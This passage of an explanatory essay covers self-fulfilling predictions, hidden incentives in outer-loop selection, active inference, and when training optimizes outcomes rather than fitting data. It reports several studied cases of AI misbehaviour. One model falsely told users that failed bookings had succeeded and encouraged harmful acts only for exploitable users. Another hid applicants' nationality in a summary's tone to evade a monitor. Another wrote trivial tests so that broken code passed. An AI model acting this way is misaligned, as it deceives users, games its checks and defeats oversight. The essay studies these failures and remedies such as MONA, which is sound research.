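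Lukas Finnveden shifted the discussion from what the machine knows to how it is trained. He argued that if developers publish its predictions, wait for the results and reward it for being right, versions that find self-fulfilling predictions have an advantage. John_Maxwell replied that this was closer to reinforcement learning, and that he had meant training on a fixed set of situations and outcomes. They agreed on most other points. Finnveden acknowledged that ordinary gradient descent treats the data as constant, but warned that developers might let published predictions influence the training data while believing the data was fixed.

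The ticket site shows how small the practical difference can be. Suppose its software sometimes changes the published forecast from 0.7 to 0.65 or 0.75 and keeps the version with the lower average loss. The expected loss is 0.2455 at 0.65 and 0.2375 at 0.75, so the software moves to 0.75, and further trials lead it to 1. As with the fifty versions of the navigation app, the selection rewards steering, although the software has no model of the fans and no concept of itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe more refined versions of this trial-and-error search as methods for minimizing performative risk. Treutlein and Hudson warn that policy gradients also bring steering back, as would an outer search that picks learning algorithms by their accumulated loss.

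Demski argued in the same discussion that self-fulfilling prophecies can also develop when the learning algorithm isn't searching for them. For example, a person might often ask the machine what they are going to do and tend to do what it predicts. This makes their behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the regular patterns, and its next predictions reinforce them.

Another commenter gave a two-outcome version. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine draws each prediction at random according to its current estimate of how often A occurs, and it doesn't account for the effect of its predictions on the outcome. If it predicts A half the time, A happens in 49.5% of cases, so it lowers its estimate to 49.5%, and A becomes rarer still. The frequency of A halves about every 69 rounds of retraining, and in the end the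 machine always predicts B and is always right.

The effect is the same as steering, since the world ends up perfectly predictable, but it happens because B is the only stable point. At the ticket site, the same kind of training leads to the least predictable result. So a data-fixed gradient can lower or raise the loss by changing the world, or do neither, depending on how people respond. An auditor who saw the world become more predictable couldn't conclude from that alone that training had rewarded the model for this.

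A capable model might work out the effects of its predictions by reasoning, even if its training never rewarded those effects. Treutlein and Hudson caution that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective on new questions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell's follow-up to his first post, considers how a predictor's belief that near-perfect predictors exist could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies. The mathematics of the data-fixed gradient can't rule this out, because it describes only what the updates reward, not everything the resulting model might compute.

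### Choosing the outcome openly

Sometimes the people who use a forecast want it to change the outcome. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses school systems that predict which students are at risk of not graduating so that schools can help them. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. A loss that rewards only accuracy is therefore unsuitable, and one could replace it with 1 − *y*, where *y* is 1 if the student graduates. This loss depends only on whether the student graduates and ignores the forecast's accuracy.

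For the ticket site, the same loss would lead to a forecast of 1 and an 80% sell-out rate. The promoter might like that, but the forecast would act as advertising and overstate the chance of a sell-out to fans.

Kim and Perdomo's method separates learning how forecasts affect outcomes from using that knowledge. It starts with data in which each person receives a random prediction or decision, and fits a model of how the outcome depends on it. For the ticket site, this would recover the formula *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*f*. The site could then use the formula to find the best forecast for any loss, whether the goal was accuracy, sell-outs or empty halls. Fitting the formula is parameter fitting, even though the formula describes how forecasts influence outcomes. The site starts optimizing outcomes when it uses the formula to choose a forecast for the results that forecast would produce.

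Platforms have a commercial reason to influence people through predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video service that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They use the term "performative power" for how much a platform can steer its participants this way. That power depends on how strongly people respond to predictions, which the theory takes as given. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, tested their results on a real initial dataset but had to model how people would react.

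A platform's ordinary records may not reveal how much its forecasts influence people. When the ticket site has settled on a forecast of 0.5, half its concerts sell out, which is equally consistent with the forecast influencing fans strongly or not at all. To distinguish the two, someone has to vary the forecast and compare the results. A platform that runs such tests to measure its influence also collects the data it would need to steer fans' behavior.

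## When an outer loop rewards effects the inner loop ignores

At the ticket site, gradient steps ignored the forecast's effect on fans, but software that tried several forecasts and kept the best one learned to exploit that effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners also come to exploit such effects when an outer loop selects among them. The learners were tiny even by 2020 standards, which makes it easy to work out what each loop rewarded.

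### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions causes a welcome shift, because its warnings make collisions rarer. If a crash predictor trained on summer data encounters snowy roads, its inputs also shift, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

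A learner can cause a shift that its training doesn't reward, so Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

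A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict. If it learns only from the current click, its training doesn't reward this, because which readers come back has no effect on that click. An outer loop that compares several recommenders after a month can reward it. Even then, the recommenders may not learn to drive those readers away, because it may be too hard to learn which articles put them off.

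Hiding the incentive for a behaviour still allows it to happen by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences as they are. People also change their minds because of good arguments, and a system with that reward would be rewarded for preventing this.

A learner may fail to steer because the incentive is hidden or because the learner is too weak to act on it. The researchers therefore designed two tasks so simple that any learner should act on the incentive if it is revealed.

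### A prediction task with a shortcut

In the first task, the learner predicts two random numbers each round and receives no other information. Both numbers average zero. The first has a variance of σ², which drops to zero if the learner's prediction of the second number in the previous round was above 0.5. The second always has a variance of 1.

The most accurate predictions are 0 and 0, which give an expected total squared error of σ² + 1. Keeping the second prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on the second number but removes all the loss on the first. With σ² = 1, the total expected loss falls from 2 to about 1.25. However, the average gradient for the second prediction *ŷ*_2 is 2*ŷ*_2, so gradient descent pulls it back to zero. The gradient doesn't include the benefit because the benefit comes from the next round's data, and the gradient is computed with the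 data held fixed.

Learners that used ordinary gradient descent didn't take the shortcut, so they passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop, which trains many learners in parallel and compares them after a fixed number of inner steps, called the interval. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the learning rates. The copies include the weights, so the method can directly select learners whose predictions cause a useful shift. In large populations, learners often failed the test, even though their loss and inner steps hadn't changed.

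### A game against one's past self

The second task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the other player is the learner itself one round earlier. Its reward depends on its last two moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
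| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the reward in the next round by 1. The inner loop gave no weight to future rewards, so a learner that did what its designers intended would defect. Cooperation would show that something was rewarding the learner for the later effects of its actions.

If a learner cooperates with probability *p* in every round, its average reward is

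*p* − ½*p* − ½

The first *p* is the reward gained from having cooperated in the previous round, and ½*p* is the reward lost by cooperating now. The inner loop treats the previous move as fixed, so it accounts only for the loss, and its steps lower *p*. But a process that compares learners by their average reward ranks those with a higher *p* above the others.

Plain learners almost always ended up defecting. With population-based training, they often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. The researchers had expected population size and interval length to have these effects. A large population is more likely to contain a learner with an unusually good result, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy that learner.

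### Longer horizons and correlated moves

One explanation is that the outer loop judges learners over a longer interval than the inner loop does. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a policy gradient that maximized total reward over the outer loop's interval. The learners then cooperated only when that interval was longer than one round.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one, where each comparison used a single reward. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher.

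They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated. The original defector faces its own earlier defection and earns −1/2. The outer loop then replaces the original with the copy, which changes nothing because both defect. One round later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so cooperators start to replace the defectors.

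Correlation can have this effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Their version counted only the current reward, averaged past results for each action, and chose at random 10% of the time. If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, the averages would be 0 for defection and −1/2 for cooperation, and the learner would defect. But after switching to defection, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 in each further round of defection, which lowers the average for defection until it is no higher than the average for cooperation.

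In three of the five runs shown in detail, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Of all 30 runs, 10 failed this way, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. Q-learning always learned to defect unless they started it with a made-up memory of a bad result from defection and a cooperative previous move. The control therefore shows that correlation can keep a learner with a one-step horizon cooperating, but not that it usually does.

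Later theory fits this result. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a 2021 analysis by Bell and colleagues of environments that depend on the agent's policy. In these environments, learners that estimate the value of actions, such as Q-learners, can settle only on a policy that is the best choice in the environment it produces. Steady cooperation doesn't meet this condition, because defecting after a cooperative move earns a higher reward. The Q-learners that failed the test kept returning to cooperation, and their value estimates for the two actions were nearly equal.

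### Context swapping and the news recommender

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs one copy of the environment for each learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates in the game then raises the score of the competitor that takes its place, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners, and no Q-learner cooperated more than half the time. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and an interval of one, where learners still cooperated on up to 20% of moves.

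The researchers then built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a reader will click, and the service puts that article at the top of the page. The top article affects both who visits and what they like. Readers become more loyal the more it interests them, and loyal types visit more often. Readers also become more interested in whatever kind of article they see at the top.

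The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, whose outer loop selected for accuracy every 10 steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. One type of reader typically came to dominate within a few hundred steps.

The shift alone isn't evidence of a revealed incentive, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation. Faster shift is also ambiguous, since a recommender that learns faster will show readers what they like sooner, so they compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than plain training below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive. The pattern appeared only when the reader types started out about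 equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here, and it made plain recommenders learn less well. The method relies on the copies of the environment being similar. In the simulation, the groups of readers grew more different over time, so a recommender that had learned about one group was badly prepared for the next. A company that swapped models between countries or customer groups might well have the same problem.

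### What this means for test-time training

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, training TTT-E2E creates no incentive to steer, because Tandon and colleagues computed the outer loss on stored text. A larger population of models or a longer interval would not create one.

Suppose a company tunes a model's starting weights on live conversations, using a loss that measures how well the model predicts users' messages. Two sets of starting weights lead to different styles of reply. One model asks open questions, and its loss on the answers averages 2.0 per token. The other asks yes-or-no questions, and its loss averages 0.7. The second model may be no better at predicting any given message, because its loss is lower only as a result of making users easier to predict. If the company keeps the starting weights with the lower loss, it rewards steering users, even though every inner step in both models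 only fits messages that users have already sent.

Live data alone would not have this effect. If the company instead tuned the starting weights with a gradient that treats the data as fixed, the incentive would be present but still hidden. If an engineer then picked the best of several finished training runs by their live loss, that would be enough to reveal the incentive.

### Choosing among deployed variants

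Companies often run this kind of outer loop by hand when they test versions of a product on users and keep the one that does best. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Engineers made many versions, used intelligence and safety tests to narrow them to a handful, and tried those on some ChatGPT users. A version called HH stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to flatter users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, but decided within days to withdraw it after users complained about the flattery.

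In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it launched the model because of positive signals from users. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

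It is therefore hard to tell how much the user test contributed. Picking one of about five candidates is weak selection, equal to two or three yes-or-no choices. It could hardly have produced a new personality, but it could favour a trait that training had already given some of the candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so the version that OpenAI went back to had a similar problem.

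More rounds of selection can make the effect much stronger. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users, each time using conversations with the latest version of the model. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else.

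Other language models played the users, so these results don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. They do suggest that tests on real users could miss harm to 2% of them, because it would barely change the average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem too. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, the model scored better on safety tests, but its harmful behaviour changed little. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, although in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

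### Giving no credit for later results

Another approach is to limit how far ahead training gives credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for agents that act in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow. With MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the credit is

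immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. It must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on that summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

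Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. With MONA, its reward stayed at about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

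This works only if the approval is independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, the loan model went back to encoding nationality. MONA also has no effect on cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers. And it rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Because of this drawback, they advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

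A realistic overseer will also make mistakes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath compared Farquhar and colleagues' published results with his own runs, in which simple classifiers learned to imitate the overseer.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
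|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent mostly failed at the task and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

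MONA also controls only the credit an agent receives during training. If a developer trains twenty agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total reward, that choice depends on what happened after each action. This is much like Krueger and colleagues' game, where each learner's updates left out later rewards but the comparison between learners included them. To avoid this, the developer would have to choose between agents by the overseer's approval or by tests that the agents' actions cannot influence.

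## Reducing prediction error by learning or by acting

A machine with sensors and motors can lower its prediction error by correcting the prediction or by changing what the sensors pick up. Both methods can reduce the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't show whether the machine is fitting parameters or optimizing outcomes.

### One error and two gradients

Suppose a controller predicts that a room is at *m* = 20 degrees, and its thermometer gives a reading of *s* = 17. The squared error is

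(*s* − *m*)² = 9

The error's derivative is 6 with respect to *m* and −6 with respect to *s*. At a rate of 0.25, a gradient step on the prediction lowers *m* to 18.5. If the controller has a heater, a step of the same size on the reading raises *s* to 18.5. Either step alone reduces the error to 2.25. Changing the prediction gives the controller a better estimate of the room's temperature but leaves the room as cold as before, while changing the reading warms the room and leaves the prediction unchanged.

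If the controller takes both steps at once, *m* and *s* meet at 18.5. In general, if each round moves the reading at rate *a* and the prediction at rate *b*, and the rates are small enough to avoid overshooting, the room ends up at

17 + 3*a*/(*a* + *b*) degrees

With *b* = 0, the prediction never changes and the room reaches 20 degrees, so the prediction works like the setting on a thermostat. With *a* = 0, the room stays at 17 degrees and the prediction gradually falls to match it, so the controller only measures the temperature.

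The two steps require different knowledge. To correct *m*, the controller needs only *m* and *s*. But it can't set *s* directly. It has to choose how many minutes *u* to run the heater, and the derivative of the error with respect to *u* is

2(*s* − *m*) × d*s*/d*u*

The last factor is the heater's effect on the room, which either the manufacturer builds into the controller or the controller learns by trial. A step on *m* uses a gradient fixed by the data, while heating the room steers its temperature toward the prediction.

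The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated a similar contrast in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record, even though the two pieces of paper may be word for word the same. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) applies it to mental states. An animal benefits when its beliefs adjust to the world, and also when the world comes to match its desires. The controller's 20 is like the shopping list if *b* = 0 and like the detective's record if *a* = 0.

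### Free energy

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, turns this two-way reduction of error into a general account of perception and action. It assumes that an organism has a model of how hidden causes produce its sensations. Ideally, the organism would minimize its surprise, −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability the model assigns to an observation *o*. But as *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* explains, real agents can't calculate surprise, because they would have to consider every possible cause of *o*.

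They can minimize free energy instead, a quantity from information theory that is never smaller than the surprise. If *q*(*h*) is the organism's current belief about the hidden cause *h*, *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives two equivalent formulas:

*F* = *D*[*q*(*h*) ‖ *p*(*h*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

*F* = *D*[*q*(*h*) ‖ *p*(*h*)] − (average of ln *p*(*o*|*h*) under *q*)

*D* measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. The first term in the second formula, called complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the model's starting assumptions. The average that follows, called accuracy, measures how well the belief explains the observation.

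For example, someone's model gives a 90% chance that the boiler at home is working. The home feels warm 90% of the time when the boiler is working and 20% of the time when it isn't. Today the home feels cold.

| Belief that the boiler works | Observation | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Cold | 0 | −2.09 | 2.09 |
| 53% | Cold | 0.45 | −1.32 | 1.77 |
| 90% | Warm | 0 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

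The best possible belief after feeling the cold is 53%. It reduces free energy to 1.77, which equals the surprise of a cold home, so no further thinking can reduce it. Warming the home reduces it much more. An action can't change the complexity directly, because *o* doesn't appear in that term. As *Extended active inference* puts it, action can only change free energy by changing sensory inputs, so it works through accuracy. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* gives a more drastic example. A person with a body temperature of 39.8 degrees who merely came to expect that temperature would not live long, so they should go to the doctor instead.

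The theory still contains two separate searches. In the equations of *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, internal states minimize the free energy of what the agent has already observed, while action selects the next observation with the lowest free energy on average. The first search is parameter fitting and the second is outcome optimization. Both use the same formula, but a machine that does the first doesn't necessarily do the second.

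### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a dialogue about why organisms, if they minimize surprise, don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The speakers are a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. *H*(*s*) is the entropy of the sensations, or how varied they are, and it is lowest in a dark room. The theory is about *H*(*s*|*m*), the average surprise relative to the agent's model. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 4% and each of four daytime scenes 24%. In the dark room its sensations never vary, but the surprise is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, at every moment. If it divides its time equally among the four scenes, its sensations vary a lot, but the average surprise is only about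 1.4. The animal should therefore leave the room, although an animal that evolved in caves has a different model and should stay.

This answers the original objection, but it makes the theory compatible with many different behaviours. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise and all see a blob of pink pixels. The first robot's model treats pink as an unlikely colour for an object in a stadium, so the robot moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second robot's model treats blobs as normal, so the robot does nothing. The third robot's model predicts texture everywhere, so the robot wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth robot has a model of football, so it recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

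Friston answers that selection would favour the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark objects that the average must be taken over some niche and period, and he doesn't see where the theory specifies them. He also doubts that every important feature of the human mind follows from minimizing free energy, since some may be accidents of evolution and culture. Friston accepts that there is a tautology here, much like the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. He maintains that the theory explains how organisms avoid surprise, for instance why they need perception.

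Other writers share some of these doubts. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark-room problem as several concerns, including whether the theory in its most general form has any substantive empirical content. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* concedes that the minimum of free energy depends on whether one builds preferences into the agent. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing which observations count as normal under its model, as well as knowing that it minimizes surprise.

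Whether a built system expects a varied world depends on its engineers. If they reward a robot with a camera for low prediction error and don't build in that expectation, Friston's reply doesn't apply, and the robot can earn a high reward by pointing its camera at a blank wall.

### Can one prediction be both a belief and a desire?

In active inference, desires are a kind of prediction. A hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry. In the theory, whether the brain revises a prediction or acts to make it true depends on "precision", the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to sensory evidence. High precision on the prediction corresponds to a low *b* in the room example.

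Yon and colleagues think the theory merges two things that have to stay separate, what a person believes and what they want. If someone's hand is at their side and they want it on a mug, one internal state can't represent both facts. According to the theory, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug and gives less weight to evidence against this until the muscles have moved it there. But people watch their hands while reaching and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Addiction is also difficult for the theory to explain, because people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

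Krupnik (2025) defends the theory against this criticism in *Born to act*, arguing that the distinction between belief and desire is unnecessary and defining desire as a series of inferences that ends with the precision of possible actions. Yon and colleagues themselves suggest that versions of the theory could restore the distinction by separating predictions about the world from predictions about one's own possible actions. They would welcome that, but they point out that the theory would then no longer explain everything with a single kind of state.

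The thermostat avoids this problem because it stores the reading and the setting as separate numbers. Engineers can build the same separation into a learning robot by deciding which weights a prediction error may change and which signals control the motors.

### A robot that trains while it moves

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, kept training a robot's network after deployment, when no reward was available. The network has an encoder, which turns camera images into features, and two heads that use those features. One head chooses the robot's action. The other compares the features before and after a move and predicts which action the robot took in between, a task known as inverse dynamics. For actions that vary continuously, the loss is

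*L* = (actual action − predicted action)²

The initial training combines this loss with ordinary reinforcement learning. After deployment, the robot trains only on *L*, taking one gradient step at every time step. These steps change the encoder and the prediction head but not the action head. The robot's behaviour still changes, because the action head receives its input from the encoder. The updates accumulate until the end of the episode.

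Hansen and colleagues chose to predict the action rather than the next features because the encoder could make the features trivial to predict. It could turn every image into the same features, which would reduce the error to zero but leave the robot with no information about what its camera sees.

Researchers trained a policy in simulation to push a cube to a target, then tested it on a real arm 25 times in each setting. They also tested it in 50 simulated configurations with a different cube, arm position and speed. The table shows success rates for the same network with and without updates during use.

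| Setting | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, ordinary table | 92% | 100% |
| Real arm, patterned tablecloth with more friction | 64% | 88% |
| Real arm, changing disco lights | 72% | 84% |
| Simulated arm, changed physics | 48% | 76% |

The difference in the first row is only two attempts. Across all the experiments, the method improved results in 31 of 36 environments, but a bad choice of inner loss made results much worse. In a maze with unfamiliar lighting, inverse-dynamics updates lowered the average score from 239 to −460, whereas a robot trained to predict how far an image had been rotated improved from −84 to 312. These averages varied a lot between runs.

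### The gradient that the robot does not compute

The robot's actions produce the data it trains on, so its encoder affects the loss in two ways. In a simplified version of the pushing task, suppose the encoder is a single number *w* that converts centimetres in the image into centimetres on the table. Training gave *w* a value of 1, but the camera is now farther away and everything looks 40% of its former size. A target 10 cm away appears 4 cm away, so the arm moves 4 cm. In the image, the arm moves 1.6 cm, so the prediction head estimates the move as 1.6 cm. The loss is (4 − 1.6)² = 5.76.

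The update treats both distances as data. The gradient is −2 × 1.6 × 2.4 = −7.68, so gradient descent increases *w*. Over repeated reaches from the same distance, *w* settles at 2.5, where the inferred and actual moves are equal. The arm then moves 2.5 × 4 = 10 cm and hits the target, although the update included no measure of whether the arm hit it.

However, *w* also determines how far the arm moves. With this effect included, the loss at this distance is (4*w* − 1.6*w*²)², and its gradient at *w* = 1 is +3.84. Descent on the full loss would therefore *lower* *w* to zero, where the arm would stay still and the prediction error would be zero. This is a small version of the dark room problem. The robot avoids it because its gradient leaves out the encoder's effect on the action and the action's effect on the next image.

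The data depend on the robot's outputs, but the updates do not reward outputs for their effect on the data. The initial training used reinforcement learning on the task, which did reward actions for their results, and the action head retains what it learned. The deployed robot is therefore a product of outcome optimization, even though its updates during use only fit the encoder.

The survey by Niu and colleagues lists feedback from tools, environments and users as a source for test-time learning, alongside self-supervised losses like that of Hansen and colleagues. It also covers policy adaptation and online skill improvement in robots. Those terms don't specify what a particular update optimizes, because a robot can fit an encoder to feedback from its environment or use the same feedback as a reward for its actions.

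### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a test that needs no access to the gradients. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in how its actions affect the world.

Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. The mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, heading right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change heads left. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not adapt if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

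A thermostat clearly fails the test, because its designers fixed the sign of d*s*/d*u* in advance. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because its weights no longer change.

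Whether a system counts as having test-time intelligence depends on what one includes in the system and how long one observes it. Niu and colleagues exclude systems that only store data during use for a later, separate training run. If a company retrains its robots every month on stored records of what worked, a robot whose weights stay fixed between retrainings does not qualify within a single month, but the robot and the retraining process together do over a longer period.

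The adapting robot is harder to classify. It coped better with the changed physics because it acts differently when its actions have different effects. But Kenton and colleagues' full procedure also checks whether a system stops responding once its actions have no effects. A mouse that can't influence whether it gets the cheese has no reason to care where the cheese is. If someone disconnected the robot's arm and played a video to its camera, the encoder would keep adapting to changes in the video, and the robot's commands would keep changing. The robot therefore isn't adapting for the sake of what its commands achieve.

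That seems to rule the robot out, but the result could change if the analyst included the inner loss as a variable. A different loss would lead to different behaviour, and a loss that ignored the robot's actions and images would end the adaptation. The procedure might well therefore label the loss as the robot's goal. This would be a false positive, since the updates in the camera example do not choose moves that lower the loss. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the choice of variables. Their proof that the procedure gives correct results also assumes that every agent chooses the best policy for its goal, which the robot does not do.

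Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a common reinforcement learning design shows that a pure predictor can be part of an agent. A "critic" predicts the reward for each action, with squared error as its loss, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. Their procedure labels both as agents, with accuracy as the critic's goal. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, because the two parts together clearly do try to influence it.

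Adaptation also isn't enough to show that a system is optimizing a result. If the influence of the ticket site's forecasts rises from a sixth of its usual strength to full strength, retraining moves the stable forecast from about 0.22 to 0.5. The site has adapted to a change in the effects of its own output, as the short definition requires. But this adaptation raises its expected loss from about 0.235 to 0.25. A site trying to lower the loss through its influence on fans would have moved its forecast toward 0.

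*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. If the ticket site were minimizing its full expected loss, it would forecast 0 or 1, so it should score poorly on that goal. The mouse should score well on getting cheese, because it changes direction exactly when doing so improves its chances.

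## Weight updates whose loss measures the result of an action

The adapting robot updated its encoder without crediting any action for its result. Other systems also update their weights during use, with almost the same gradient step, but they credit actions for their results and so optimize outcomes, even though they adjust only internal parameters.

### A prediction step multiplied by a result

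Suppose the navigation app can send a driver along the motorway or the coast road. It chooses the motorway with probability *p* = 0.5, which it computes from a logit *z*. If the app only had to predict which road the driver would take, and the driver took the motorway, the gradient for *z* would be 1 − *p* = 0.5.

Now suppose that the app makes the choice and earns a reward *R*, the number of minutes it saves compared with the driver's usual trip. Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward over the possible actions *a*,

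*J*(θ) = Σ_a *p*_θ(*a*) *R*(*a*)

The app can estimate the policy gradient by trying one action and seeing what happens. Its training step then differs from a prediction step by a single factor:

prediction: θ ← θ + η ∇log *p*_θ(*a*)

policy gradient: θ ← θ + η *R*(*a*) ∇log *p*_θ(*a*)

Say the motorway costs the driver 4 minutes and the coast road saves 6. Trying the motorway gives a gradient of −4 × 0.5 = −2, and trying the coast road gives 6 × (−0.5) = −3. Both push *z* down, toward the coast road. The average is −2.5, which is also the derivative of the expected saving, −4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), with respect to *z*. (Training only on texts that pass a test is the special case in which *R* is 0 or 1.)

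The reward enters the step as a plain number. Unlike the controller with the heater, the app needs no model of how its actions affect the result, because it tries actions and weights each one by what happened. An auditor wouldn't find a derivative through the traffic in the app's code, even though training rewards the app for getting drivers through the traffic faster. A list of the weights each step changes wouldn't help the auditor either, since it could be the same for both kinds of step.

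### Training on one problem to beat a record

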